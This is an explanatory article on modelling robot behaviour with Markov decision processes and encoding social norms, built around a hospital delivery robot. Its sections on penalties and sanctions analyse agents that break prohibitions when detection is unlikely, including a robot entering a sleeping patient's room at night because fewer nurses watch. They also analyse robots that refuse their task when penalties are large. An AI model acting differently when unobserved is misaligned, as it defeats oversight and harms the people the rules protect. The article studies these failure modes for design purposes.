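# Markov decision process models of robot behaviour and how to extend them to social norms

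## How a Markov decision process chooses a robot's actions

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step, where chance partly determines the outcome of each action. The model came from operations research in the 1950s, and economists, ecologists and engineers use versions of it. Roboticists use it for decisions above the level of motor control, such as which room to go to next, when to recharge, and whether to wait or carry on. A designer describes the robot's task in numbers, and an algorithm works out which actions bring the most reward, on average, over the whole task.

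Robots in hospitals and homes also have to take social norms into account. A social norm is an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, which enough members of a community follow and demand of each other. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) extend a simple MDP to support such norms.

An older way to control a robot is the finite state machine, a hand-written table that lists what the robot does next for each situation and signal. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, recommend it for settings where a designer can foresee every relevant situation, but it has no measure of which behaviours are better than others. With an MDP, the designer specifies how much outcomes are worth, and an algorithm computes the rules of behaviour.

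### The parts of the model

Suppose a hospital robot has to bring medicine from the pharmacy to a nurses' station. The short route takes two moves, one into a room where a patient is in bed and one out through the far door to the station. The long route follows the corridor and takes four moves. The robot can also wait where it is. It loses 1 point for every move or wait and gains 10 for delivering the medicine.

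The states of an MDP are the situations that the model distinguishes. This model has six: the pharmacy, the patient room, three stretches of corridor, and the station. The station is a terminal state, meaning the task ends there with no further reward or cost.

In each state the robot has a set of available actions, which can differ widely between states. At the pharmacy it can enter the room, take the corridor or wait. Everywhere else before the station it can go on or wait. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) describes a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that can warn a person about a harmful mess only while they are in the same room.

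The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. In the hospital every move succeeds, so every transition probability is 0 or 1. Real wheels slip, and models of real buildings account for this. In the indoor navigation problems of *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026), the action "forward" moves the robot one cell with probability 0.88, leaves it where it was with probability 0.11, and moves it two cells with probability 0.01.

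The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the number of points the robot receives when action a takes it from s to s′. In the hospital, every move or wait earns −1, except the move that reaches the station, which earns 10 − 1 = 9. (Control engineers usually write the same thing as costs to minimise.) The designer picks these numbers, which determine how the robot trades one outcome against another. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot that collects empty cans for 1 point each and loses 3 points whenever its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. Whether that robot keeps searching with a low battery depends on how many cans it can expect to find, how likely the battery is to die, and the size of the rescue penalty, which cancels the points from three cans.

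Most MDPs also include a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so a reward of 1 that is k steps away is worth γ to the power k. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives it two roles. It keeps the total finite when a task has no end, and it favours reaching the goal sooner. For example, at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. The hospital task ends at delivery and already penalises time, so it needs no discount, and γ is 1. If γ were 0, only the next reward would count, and the robot would have no reason to prefer leaving the pharmacy to standing still, because every first action there has a reward of −1.

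### The Markov property

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a restriction on the state rather than on the world, so the state has to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future.

Suppose that the hospital robot stalls more often as its battery runs down. A freshly charged robot and a nearly flat one in the same stretch of corridor then have different chances of stalling, but they are in the same state if the model records only location. Adding the battery level to the state restores the Markov property. As Murphy points out, the designer can in principle always restore it by enlarging the state until it holds the entire history. But each added feature multiplies the number of states, so ten battery levels turn six states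 into sixty.

### Policies and their values

A policy, written π, assigns each state either an action or a probability for each available action. Kasenberg and Scheutz distinguish stationary policies, which depend only on the current state, from policies that depend on the robot's entire history. For a plain MDP like the hospital task, some stationary policy with one fixed action per state is optimal.

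The value function V^π(s) is the expected total reward from state s onwards if the robot follows π. At the pharmacy, the value is −1 + 9 = 8 for the policy that goes through the patient room and −1 − 1 − 1 + 9 = 6 for the corridor policy. A policy of waiting at the pharmacy forever loses a point at every step, so it has no finite value.

"Expect" here means an average over chance outcomes. If each move in the hospital failed with probability 0.11 and left the robot in place, a successful move would take 1/0.89, or about 1.12, attempts on average. The room route would then be worth about 7.75 and the corridor about 5.51. The room route still ranks higher, but on a bad day the robot might need five or six attempts to get through the room. Gammelli and colleagues call this objective risk-neutral because it ranks policies only by average performance. A policy with a rare, very bad outcome can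 therefore outrank a steadier one. Designers can use other criteria, such as worst-case performance, but the average is by far the most common.

### The Bellman equation and value iteration

The points for two routes can be added up by hand, but a real building has far too many routes for that, and chance multiplies their number. The principle of optimality makes it unnecessary to compare complete routes. If the best route from the pharmacy passes through a certain spot, the rest of that route must be the best route from that spot. Otherwise, the robot could improve the whole route by switching to a better ending. For each state, it is therefore enough to know how much the states next to it are worth.

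The Bellman optimality equation puts this into symbols. If V(s) is the value of state s under the best possible policy, then

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

The bracket adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the robot's next state. The sum averages this over all possible next states, and the maximum selects the action with the highest average. Each nonterminal state has one such equation, with the unknown V on both sides.

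Richard Bellman described a simple way to solve these equations, value iteration, in 1957. It begins with a guess and improves it in sweeps:

1. Set V(s) to 0 for every state.
2. For each state and each available action, work out the right-hand side of the equation, using the values from the previous sweep.
3. Make the highest of these results the new V(s). The terminal state stays at 0.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing or, in large problems, until they change by less than some small threshold.
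5. In each state, choose the action that gives the highest result.

For the hospital robot the sweeps go as follows.

| Sweep | Pharmacy | Patient room | Corridor 1 | Corridor 2 | Corridor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 9 | −1 | −1 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | −2 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The first sweep accounts for only one move. The patient room and the last stretch of corridor are one move from the station, so their value rises to 9, while everywhere else the robot can only lose a point. In the second sweep, the pharmacy's value becomes −1 + 9 = 8 because it is next to the patient room. The first stretch of corridor is still too far from the station for its value to rise, and it gets its final value of 7 in the third sweep. The fourth sweep changes nothing, so the procedure stops.

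Under the policy, the robot takes the action with the highest value. At the pharmacy, entering the patient room is worth −1 + 9 = 8, taking the corridor −1 + 7 = 6, and waiting −1 + 8 = 7, so the robot goes through the patient room. Waiting is worth more than taking the corridor because the robot can still take the short route after waiting one step.

The pharmacy's value was correct as soon as the calculation found the first complete route, but this is not always the case. Gammelli and colleagues give an example on a small map, where the calculation finds a route with a cost of 19 after three steps. Two steps later, it finds a route with more moves but a cost of 18, which an algorithm that stopped at the first complete route would have missed.

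The hospital calculation treats the room as a state with a value of 9, just as it treats the last stretch of corridor as a state, and it doesn't refer to the patient. Malle and colleagues call a robot that follows a strict MDP "the ultimate rationally selfish agent", because the value of each action comes entirely from the reward of the transition it achieves.

Value iteration takes little computation at this scale. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2011) estimates that the time for one sweep grows with the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which for the hospital is at most 3 × 6 × 6 = 108 elementary operations. The difficulty comes from the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten features with ten possible values each already give ten billion states. This growth is called the curse of dimensionality,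 and it affects any proposal to make a robot more considerate by having it keep track of more things.

### Planning, learning and incomplete information

Value iteration is a planning method, so it needs the transition probabilities and rewards in advance. This is difficult for physical robots because friction and contact between objects are hard to model accurately. Reinforcement learning methods let an agent improve its policy from the transitions and rewards it experiences, without knowing the model beforehand. A learning robot in the hospital would try both routes, keep track of the points, and eventually arrive at the same values of 8 and 6, but it would enter the patient room several times while learning. Gammelli and colleagues regard reinforcement learning as an approximate form of the planning calculation that keeps the value function and the Bellman equation but gives up exactness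 to handle problems too large or too poorly understood for planning.

Inverse reinforcement learning works in the other direction. It recovers an unknown reward function from an expert's demonstrations, as Guo, Wang and colleagues define it in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*.

Planning and learning, as described so far, both assume that the robot knows which state it is in. Under partial observability, the robot receives only incomplete or noisy observations of the state and has to act on a belief, which assigns a probability to each state it might be in. For instance, a robot in front of a closed door may not know whether a patient is behind it. Murphy calls solving such problems exactly "wildly intractable", so practical systems use approximations.

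### Where a norm can enter the model

Suppose that the hospital has a norm against robots passing through occupied patient rooms. The model offers several places to put it.

One way to add a norm is to change the reward. The designer can subtract points for entering the room and leave the rest of the model as it is. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* already suggests negative rewards for a robot "when it bumps into things or when somebody yells at it". The same chapter advises designers to use the reward to express what they want achieved, not how. That advice fits norms awkwardly, because norms are very often about how a robot achieves its goal, such as whether it enters the room while delivering the hospital's medicine.

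A designer can instead leave the rewards unchanged and restrict what the robot may do. If the designer removes "enter the room" from the actions available at the pharmacy, the best remaining policy is to take the corridor, which earns 6 points. A restriction can also apply to a whole policy, such as a limit on how often the robot passes through occupied rooms on average.

Some norms require adding information to the state. A model that records only location cannot represent a rule that the robot must knock before it enters, because a robot that has knocked and one that has not are in the same state. Kasenberg and Scheutz handle rules about sequences by pairing each state with a record of how far the rule has progressed, which produces a larger model called a product MDP. If a norm depends on circumstances, such as whether the patient is asleep, the state or a separate description of the context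 must include them. Each yes-or-no feature added to the state doubles the number of states and roughly quadruples the bound on the time for one sweep of value iteration.

Finally, the robot can learn any of these parts from people's demonstrations, corrections or instructions. Guo and colleagues object to hand-written rewards because developers must specify exact values for complying with and violating every norm in every situation. Learning from demonstrations avoids this, but someone has to supply norm-compliant examples from the contexts in which the robot will work, and the number of contexts grows much as the number of states does.

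## What a norm is, and what a plain reward leaves out

The hospital's rule against passing through occupied patient rooms could enter the MDP as a reward, as a restriction or as an addition to the state. Choosing among these takes a more exact account of what a norm is. Malle and colleagues supply one by splitting their definition (an instruction that enough members of a community follow, and demand of each other, in a given context) into five parts. In symbols, a norm N is:

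N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

S is the community, C the context and A the action. D is the deontic operator ("deontic" means concerning duty), which marks the action as required, permitted or forbidden, and f is the force of the demand. P is the norm's prevalence, or how far the community obeys it. (In an MDP, P stands for the transition probability instead.)

For the hospital's rule, S is the staff and patients, C is a delivery that could go through a room with a patient in bed, and A is passing through that room. If staff firmly object to A but would forgive it in an emergency, D_f might be −0.8, on a scale from −1 (strongest prohibition) through 0 (permission) to +1 (strongest prescription). If nine in ten people who could use the short cut walk round instead, P is 0.9.

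Some evidence suggests that people think of norms in degrees. Malle's *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* describes four studies in which people consistently ranked "frowned upon" as weaker than "unacceptable", and "unacceptable" as weaker than "forbidden". Prescriptions have a similar range, from "suggested" to "required". But a shared ranking of words doesn't give a designer the numbers a planner can use, such as how many minutes of delay a robot should accept to avoid an action that is "frowned upon".

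Demand for a behaviour and its prevalence usually rise and fall together, but not always. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, point out that when norms change, people may go on demanding something that fewer and fewer of them do. Their definition of a norm also leaves out sanctions. Violations often lead to criticism or punishment, but a norm can exist without anyone ever having needed to enforce it.

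### Preferences, goals and values

Many people queue for coffee and put milk in it, but only queueing is a norm, because people demand that other customers queue, not that they take milk. This demand, or deontic force, separates norms from preferences and goals, and a robot that only counted how often people do things would miss it. The line between goals and norms is less sharp for a hospital robot than for a person, because the robot's goals include deliveries that the staff demand it make.

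A norm names an action and a context, while a value is a broader ideal, such as loyalty or honesty, that a person can serve through many different actions. Malle and Scheutz (2015), in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, describe a hierarchy with concrete rules at the bottom ("don't eat with your fingers"), principles such as politeness to the elderly in the middle, and values such as respect at the top. In the hospital, keeping out of an occupied room and knocking before entering both serve respect for patients. A robot given only the value would have to work out these actions for itself, while one given only the rules would have no guidance when a patient is lying in a bed in the corridor.

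### What norm competence requires

In the 2019 paper, Malle and colleagues derive six requirements for a norm-competent agent from the properties of human norms.

The agent has to distinguish prescriptions, permissions and prohibitions because they affect planning differently. A prescription gives the agent a goal, with a priority that depends on how strongly the community demands it. A permission confirms a goal that the agent already has. A prohibition stops the agent from pursuing a goal if reaching it involves a forbidden action or result. Checking every possible plan against every prohibition would take far too much computation, so the paper suggests that the agent rely mainly on the prescriptions for the current context and ask for clarification when its goal is not among them.

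The agent also has to recognise its context from cues such as the room, the time of day and the roles of the people present. For each norm, it needs an estimate of prevalence, which a designer supplies at first and the agent corrects by watching people and asking them. It also needs an estimate of demand, which it can base on prevalence, how forcefully people voice the norm and how severely they react to violations. When norms conflict, it should minimise the total penalty for violating them, with larger penalties for stronger norms. Finally, the agent has to organise its norms. One guess is that they may form a network that links norms which tend to apply in the same contexts, with the most widely shared ones at the centre, but psychologists know little about how people organise theirs.

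The six-state hospital model meets none of these requirements, because it has only a goal and a penalty for time taken. A designer who wants to add norms has to first find out which ones the community has.

### Which norms people list for a scene

Malle and colleagues tried two ways of finding out. For the norm-generation experiment, they recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw four pictures from a set of eight everyday scenes that included a library, a beach, a restaurant and a boardroom. They had up to 60 seconds per picture to type what one is "supposed to do here" or, in the other condition, "not allowed to do here". Two research assistants then grouped answers that meant the same thing, so "read" and "read a book" counted as one norm.

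People typed between 3.7 and 7.4 norms per scene on average, with about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions. The researchers took the ten most common norms of each type for each scene, which made 80 prescriptions and 80 prohibitions. Seventy of the prescriptions (87.5%) were in the top ten for only one scene. For prohibitions they report 37 (46%), but their breakdown of the repeated prohibitions adds up to 41, which leaves 39 unique ones. That matches the 48.8% in *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021), a fuller account of the experiment.

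The 2021 paper also checks whether the method measures norms at all. When the researchers asked a new group what came to mind in each scene, the answers were very different. For the restaurant, only one of the ten most common prescriptions matched any of the ten most common associations. A replication with 120 people per type of norm used the word "forbidden" instead of "not allowed", in case the negation had slowed people down. The prohibitions people gave were still fewer, less agreed upon and less specific to one scene.

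### Which norms people recognise

People can leave a norm off a list and still accept that it applies. In the norm-detection experiment, Malle and colleagues showed 100 people pictures of four scenes, each with 14 actions, and asked them to press a Yes or No key for whether each action was prescribed in that scene or, in the other condition, prohibited. For each scene, seven actions were local, meaning that people had listed them for that scene in the first experiment, and seven were nonlocal, taken from the lists for other scenes.

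Participants said yes to 92% or 93% of the local prescriptions, depending on the wording of the question, and to 48% or 52% of the nonlocal ones. They said yes to between 70% and 82% of the prohibitions, with only somewhat higher rates for local ones. They took 1.10 to 1.16 seconds to say yes to local prescriptions, 1.29 to 1.38 seconds for nonlocal prescriptions, and 1.38 to 1.54 seconds for prohibitions, whether local or nonlocal.

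The 2021 version of the experiment used all eight scenes, and 350 people completed it. Malle and colleagues report these averages:

| | Local prescriptions | Nonlocal prescriptions | Local prohibitions | Nonlocal prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | 95% | 51% | 83% | 68% |
| Time to answer "yes" | 1,087 ms | 1,330 ms | 1,522 ms | 1,374 ms |

Some people say yes more readily than others, so the researchers also calculated d′, which measures how well people tell two groups of items apart, regardless of how readily they say yes. A d′ of 0 means a person can't tell the groups apart. The average was 1.44 for prescriptions and 0.50 for prohibitions.

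The researchers suggest that seeing a scene immediately brings its prescriptions to mind, while people look up a prohibition only once they are considering the action. For example, some beaches need a rule against nudity, but none needs one against murder. This explanation fits the fast answers to local prescriptions. It doesn't account for the slower answers to local prohibitions than to nonlocal ones, which the researchers say they can't readily explain. The detection results also weaken the 87.5% figure from the first experiment. People accepted about half of the prescriptions from other scenes, so norms overlap between contexts more than the lists suggest.

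The 2020 chapter concludes that a robot must know the prescriptions for every context it enters, since people will immediately think of them and expect the robot to follow them. But the rule about patient rooms is a prohibition, and a designer who asks nurses to list the ward's norms could easily miss it. Showing the nurses candidate actions from the planner would be safer. Value iteration selects the route through the patient room, and the designer can ask them whether a robot may go that way.

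The experiments are a limited guide to hospitals. The participants were online workers who judged photographs, and their answers were about people in roles such as farm worker. Staff may expect something different of a robot. The 2021 paper also suggests that dangerous settings might bring more prohibitions to mind than a beach or a library does. For a nurse-assistant robot, Malle and colleagues would add training materials, hospital manuals and interviews to the surveys.

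### Is a reward-maximising robot selfish?

The 2020 chapter argues that an MDP without extensions cannot adequately represent norms. It describes a selfish robot, for which "the end entirely justifies the means". Norms, by contrast, favour actions that benefit the community but disadvantage the individual, and they give actions a value apart from their results.

"Selfish" describes the hospital robot only loosely, because the 10 points it gets for a delivery represent medicine that a patient needs. An MDP maximises whatever the designer decides to count, which can include benefits to other people. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) reject reward maximisation as an account of human norms, but they report that some of the theories they oppose distinguish selfish maximisation from maximisation with "other-regarding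 preferences". Malle and colleagues themselves note that a reward function can include other people's interests and ethical rules.

Their argument about means and ends rests on an example in which delivering information politely is better than delivering it bluntly, even though the outcome, "information delivered", is the same. Suppose the hospital robot can make its last move to the station either by announcing itself or by rolling up in silence. Both moves lead to the same terminal state and earn 9. If the reward depended only on the state the robot reaches, the robot would have no reason to prefer one to the other. But the reward function R(s, a, s′) also depends on the action, so the designer can make the robot announce itself every time by lowering the reward for a silent arrival to 8.

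Another reply discussed in the chapter is that the person treated politely is happier, so the outcomes differ. The chapter's objection is that the robot would then have to represent people's psychological states and have a reward function tuned to them. A reward attached to the action requires neither, since the robot loses a point for staying silent whether or not anyone minds.

The example generalises. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that for any policy with one fixed action per state, some reward function makes that policy optimal. One such function gives 0 for the policy's action in each state and −1 for every other action. A designer who could specify these rewards would already know what the robot should do in every state and would not need a planner. Still, the construction shows that the model can express norms, at least those that depend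 only on the current state and action.

### Custom and history

Norms also favour what other members of the community have done in the past. According to Malle and colleagues, taking this history into account directly violates the Markov property, and building it into the state would quickly lead to a computational explosion.

How much the history enlarges the state space depends on what the robot needs from it. The paper's definition condenses the community's past behaviour into one number, the prevalence P. Customs rarely change during one delivery, so the robot can treat P as fixed while it plans, and someone can update it overnight. The state then contains no history. If customs did shift while the robot was working, the planner would have to track them. Ten levels of prevalence for one norm would be as manageable as ten battery levels, but twenty norms with ten levels each would multiply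 the hospital's six states by 10 to the power 20, making the state space unmanageably large.

A norm can also depend on the robot's own past. Suppose the staff don't mind which side of the corridor the robot keeps to, as long as it never switches. The acceptable policies are then "left in all three stretches" and "right in all three stretches". If the state records only location, no reward function ranks both of these policies above all the mixtures. Left would have to earn more than right in the third stretch for "all left" to beat "left, left, right", but right would have to earn more than left in that same stretch for "all right" to beat "right, right, left".

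Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that such tasks exist, using the example of a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction. They also generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether any reward function could distinguish each set from all other policies. In nearly every setting they tried, no reward function could do this for some of the sets, so the problem is not limited to contrived cases. The designer of the hospital robot can either pick a side in advance or add the chosen side to the state.

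### Norms that take strict priority

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* identifies a further limit, which the 2020 chapter does not raise. Suppose the hospital gives the patient-room norm strict priority over speed, so that no saving of time makes up for a greater chance of entering the room. A careless policy goes through the room on one delivery in a hundred and otherwise takes the corridor, averaging 6.02 points. A slow policy never enters the room but waits ten steps at the pharmacy before taking the corridor, averaging −4. The slow policy is better under strict priority, but a penalty of 100 points for entering the room lowers the careless policy's average only to 5.02, which is still far ahead. The penalty would have to exceed 1,002 points to reverse the order, and it would have to be larger still if the slow policy waited longer.

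Skalse and Abate prove that, apart from degenerate cases, no single reward function reproduces a strict ranking of this kind over all policies. The same holds for objectives of the form "reach this threshold first, then maximise that". A reward function can still rank the best policy first, and in the hospital that policy is to take the corridor without waiting. They care about the rest of the ranking because algorithms rarely find the best policy in complex environments and have to choose among imperfect ones.

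This limit affects only norms that the hospital would never trade off against others. Norms that people do trade off don't need strict priority. Malle and colleagues, for example, want a robot that will break a moderate prohibition to obey a strong prescription, as a person might lie to save a life.

Some norms concern what the robot could do rather than what it does. Skalse and Abate give the example of an instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting point. A hospital might similarly require that a robot never park where it could not get out of the way of an emergency bed. A designer with a map of the building can list the forbidden parking spots and penalise them, but has to redo the list for every building.

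### Acting without knowing the outcome

Malle and colleagues also argue that norms help when the robot cannot predict an action's outcome. A norm-competent robot can perform a prescribed action even if it has never received a reward for it, because it relies on the community's judgment that complying will have an acceptable result.

Suppose the hospital has a norm that robots answer when a patient speaks to them, and the robot doesn't know how long the conversation will last. The designer can give answering a reward of 2 points without predicting the delay. But the Bellman equation also adds the value of the next state, which depends on the delay. If answering takes between zero and five steps, and each step loses a point, it could leave the robot anywhere from 2 points better off to 3 points worse off than moving on. A planner needs probabilities for these delays before it can choose, whereas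 a robot that follows the rule can answer without them.

So this objection does apply to planning with a plain MDP. A learning robot could estimate the delays by trial and error, but some of its errors would be bad for the patients. A robot that follows the rule and never predicts outcomes also cannot recognise bad ones, such as its answer waking the patient in the next bed.

### What one number per transition leaves out

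A reward function gives a total for each transition but doesn't record the reasons for it. Suppose the reward for moving from the pharmacy into the patient room is −4 instead of −1. The room route is then worth −4 + 9 = 5, less than the corridor's 6, so the robot stays out of the room. The extra 3-point penalty could represent a hospital norm, one patient's wish or a steep ramp that drains the battery, and the robot would behave identically in each case. If a bed then blocks the corridor, the right response depends on the reason for the penalty. A nurse could waive the norm and the patient could give consent, but the ramp would drain the battery even if the robot had permission to enter.

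Malle and colleagues made a related criticism of learning methods in 2019. An agent that learns only from rewards or observed behaviour can report which action is best in a context, but not whether a norm, a desire or a habit makes it so. It also can't recognise a conflict between norms, since it has no separate norms to compare. On their account, an agent complies with a norm only if it knows that the community follows and demands it, and acts for that reason. The robot with −4 in its reward function conforms to the norm without complying with it, and would keep avoiding the room after the staff had dropped the rule. To meet this objection, the robot needs an explicit record of the norms alongside the reward. *What Properties of Norms can we Implement in Robots?* (2023) explores placing norms outside the MDP, in behaviour trees, which arrange a robot's checks and actions in a branching structure.

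Reward values for norms are also hard to set. Abel and colleagues cite an earlier remark that it is hard to assign a meaningful value to scuffing a wall. Malle and colleagues contrast a saving of one kilowatt-hour, which is easy to measure and means the same next year, with rewards for following norms, which are often underspecified, may need revision in new situations and can change unexpectedly. They propose measuring efficiency on the scale of deontic force instead of measuring norms in units of reward.

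Psychologists face the same problem when they model people. In *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance*, Morris and Cushman (2018) fit several theories of why people follow norms into the reinforcement learning framework. Leibo and colleagues accept that reward-based theories can explain many of the same facts as their own, but they object that the modeller has to supply the rewards from outside, with little evidence for what they should be, and that small changes in the order of the rewards can dramatically alter the results. In their theory, people ask what "a person such as I" does in such a situation and complete the pattern from what their culture has taught them.

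A reward value that works well in one building may not work in another. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them, even when the environments share the same states and actions.

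## Norms as penalties in the reward

When a designer puts norms into the reward, each violation costs the robot a fixed number of points. The extended reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) − Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ(s, a, s′)

R is the task reward, vᵢ is 1 if the transition violates norm i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the penalty for violating that norm. Value iteration works as before, with R′ in place of R. *NormGym* (2026), a test of how well AI agents learn the norms of an unfamiliar community, uses this form with a single norm. An agent new to the community receives its task reward minus a fixed amount λ each time the community sanctions it. The agent doesn't know the norm, but it can see which of its own and other agents' actions draw sanctions.

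Deciding by hand whether each transition violates a norm is a lot of work. *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (2019) automates it. The designer states the norms once, and the system generates rewards from them while the robot learns, so the same norms can be used in different domains and with different learning algorithms. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses automated logical deduction to determine whether an action complies in a given state, and puts the punishments in a separate reward function from the one for the task. However, proving that an action violates a norm doesn't determine how large the penalty should be.

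### How large a penalty has to be

Without a penalty, the route through the patient room is worth 8 points and the corridor 6. A penalty of w for entering the room lowers that route's value to 8 − w, so the robot takes the corridor only if w is greater than 2. This threshold equals the 2 points the robot saves by breaking the norm (two moves at 1 point each) and does not depend on how much the patient minds.

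The threshold changes with the building and the task. If each move failed with probability 0.11, the robot would lose an average of 2.25 points on the two extra moves, and a penalty of 2.1 would no longer be enough. In a building where the corridor is six moves longer than the short cut, the penalty would have to exceed 6.

Suppose the robot loses 5 points instead of 1 for every move or wait during an urgent delivery. The room route is then worth 10 − 2 × 5 = 0 and the corridor route 10 − 4 × 5 = −10, so the threshold is 10. A penalty of 5 keeps the robot out of the room on routine runs but not on urgent ones.

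| Delivery | Penalty for entering | Room route | Corridor | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0 | 8 | 6 | Room |
| Routine | 5 | 3 | 6 | Corridor |
| Urgent | 5 | −5 | −10 | Room |
| Urgent | 11 | −11 | −10 | Corridor |

Whether the robot's behaviour in the third row is acceptable depends on why the delivery is urgent. If a patient urgently needs the medicine, the robot does what the staff would want, since they object to the short cut but would forgive it in an emergency. Nobody had to list this exception in advance. But if the cost of a move rises to 5 because a manager wants to clear a backlog at the pharmacy, the robot still goes through the room, and the staff would probably not forgive that.

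In *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) argue that a reward can represent a norm only as a penalty, which a large enough gain will outweigh. They point out that societies have largely accepted this for speed limits, and a driver in enough of a hurry may choose to pay the fine. They think norms against fraud or breaches of confidence differ, because the violator's gain is no reason at all to break them. Such a norm can still give way to another norm, as when someone breaks a confidence to prevent serious harm. If the patient-room norm is like this, a patient in danger could justify entering, but a backlog of any size could not. The designer could add the reason for the urgency to the state and lower the penalty only for medical emergencies, but would then be writing out the exceptions by hand again.

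### Penalties that are too small or too large

A designer who never wants the robot to enter could set the penalty far above anything the robot could gain. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) objects that if the reward has no upper bound, no penalty guarantees compliance. This problem doesn't arise in a single hospital delivery, where the robot can save only so many moves, but it might if the robot works indefinitely. Suppose the robot could prop open a fire door, against the rules, and save two moves on every later delivery. A one-off penalty of 100 points would not deter it if it expected to make more than 50 later deliveries.

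When violations can happen by accident, very large penalties can also make a robot avoid its task. Suppose that on one corridor run in a hundred, someone pushing a bed forces the robot into an occupied room. With a penalty of 1,000 points, this risk lowers the corridor's value by an average of 10 points, from 6 to −4. A robot that could decline the delivery for 0 points would decline it. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) describes the same effect when a norm has strict priority over everything else. If some risk of violation is unavoidable, the agent may ignore its task completely to avoid making the risk even slightly larger.

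*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* also considers multiplying the reward by zero when the robot violates a norm. In the hospital this would backfire, because the move into the patient room has a reward of −1. Multiplying by zero raises it to 0, so the room route would be worth 9 points instead of 8. A second violation in the same step would also leave the reward unchanged. The *Pinocchio* design instead estimates expected reward and expected violations separately for each action, and limits the robot to the actions with the fewest expected violations. It also counts distant but inevitable violations in full, whereas an ordinary penalty 20 steps away would shrink to 12% of its size with a discount factor of 0.9.

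### Sanctions in the normative MDP

This penalty exists only in the robot's own calculations. In a real hospital, people respond to the violations they notice. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) distinguishes two ways of enforcing norms on software agents: regimentation, which makes violations impossible but reduces the agents' autonomy, and sanctioning, which discourages violations with something like a fine.

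Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski (2010), in *Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents*, model sanctioning with MDPs. Their agent is self-interested and breaks a norm whenever it expects to gain by doing so. Each norm specifies an agent, an action, a state, whether the action is obligatory or prohibited in that state, and the reaction to a violation. The reaction consists of two tables, one listing the actions the agent gains or loses and the other listing the changes to its transition probabilities.

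The agent plans as follows:

1. It decides which norms it is willing to consider breaking. For every other norm, it deletes the prohibited action from its options or, if the norm is an obligation, deletes everything except the obligatory action.
2. For each norm it might break, it makes a copy of its MDP and edits the copy to include the reaction.
3. It links the original to the copies. If the authorities detect violations of norm i with probability Pᵢ, the forbidden action leads into the copy with probability Pᵢ and leaves the agent in the original with probability 1 − Pᵢ.
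4. It solves the combined MDP with an ordinary algorithm.

Suppose that a nurse who catches the robot in the patient room sends it back to the pharmacy and bars it from the room for the rest of the delivery. In the edited copy, "go on" from the patient room leads to the pharmacy, where "enter the room" is no longer available. If the nurse catches it, the robot spends one move going in, one coming back and four in the corridor, for a total of −1 − 1 + 6 = 4 points. Otherwise it gets the usual 8. If she catches it 30% of the time, entering gives an average of 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.8 points, which is more than the 6 for the corridor, so the robot goes in. If she catches it more than 50% of the time, the corridor is better. Nobody has to choose a penalty for the sanction, because the four extra moves already lower the total by 4 points.

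The copy doubles the hospital's six states to twelve, because each state must now also show whether the nurse has caught the robot. Each additional norm would add another copy of the six states, so five norms would make 36. Representing a robot under two sanctions at once would require further copies.

Fines are simpler to calculate. If entering the room carries a fine of 5 points and a nurse catches the robot 30% of the time, the expected fine is 1.5. The room route is worth 6.5, more than the corridor's 6, so the robot enters. If she catches it half the time, the expected fine is 2.5, the room route is worth 5.5, and the robot complies. The break-even point is 40%. On an urgent run, where entering saves 10 points, a fine of 5 wouldn't deter the robot even if she caught it every time.

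Because the robot maximises its expected reward, only the product of the fine and the detection probability matters. A fine of 25 applied one time in ten deters it as much as a fine of 5 applied half the time. Fagundes and colleagues describe the detection probability as a measure of impunity in the system, and high impunity as an incentive to break the rules.

### Penalties and forecasts of detection

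A robot with a penalty of 2.5 for entering the patient's room and a robot that expects a 50% chance of a 5-point fine behave identically during the day. At night, when fewer nurses are about, the chance of detection might fall to 10% and the expected fine to 0.5. The second robot then starts going through the room, just when the patient is asleep. The first robot still takes the corridor, because its penalty applies whether or not anyone is watching.

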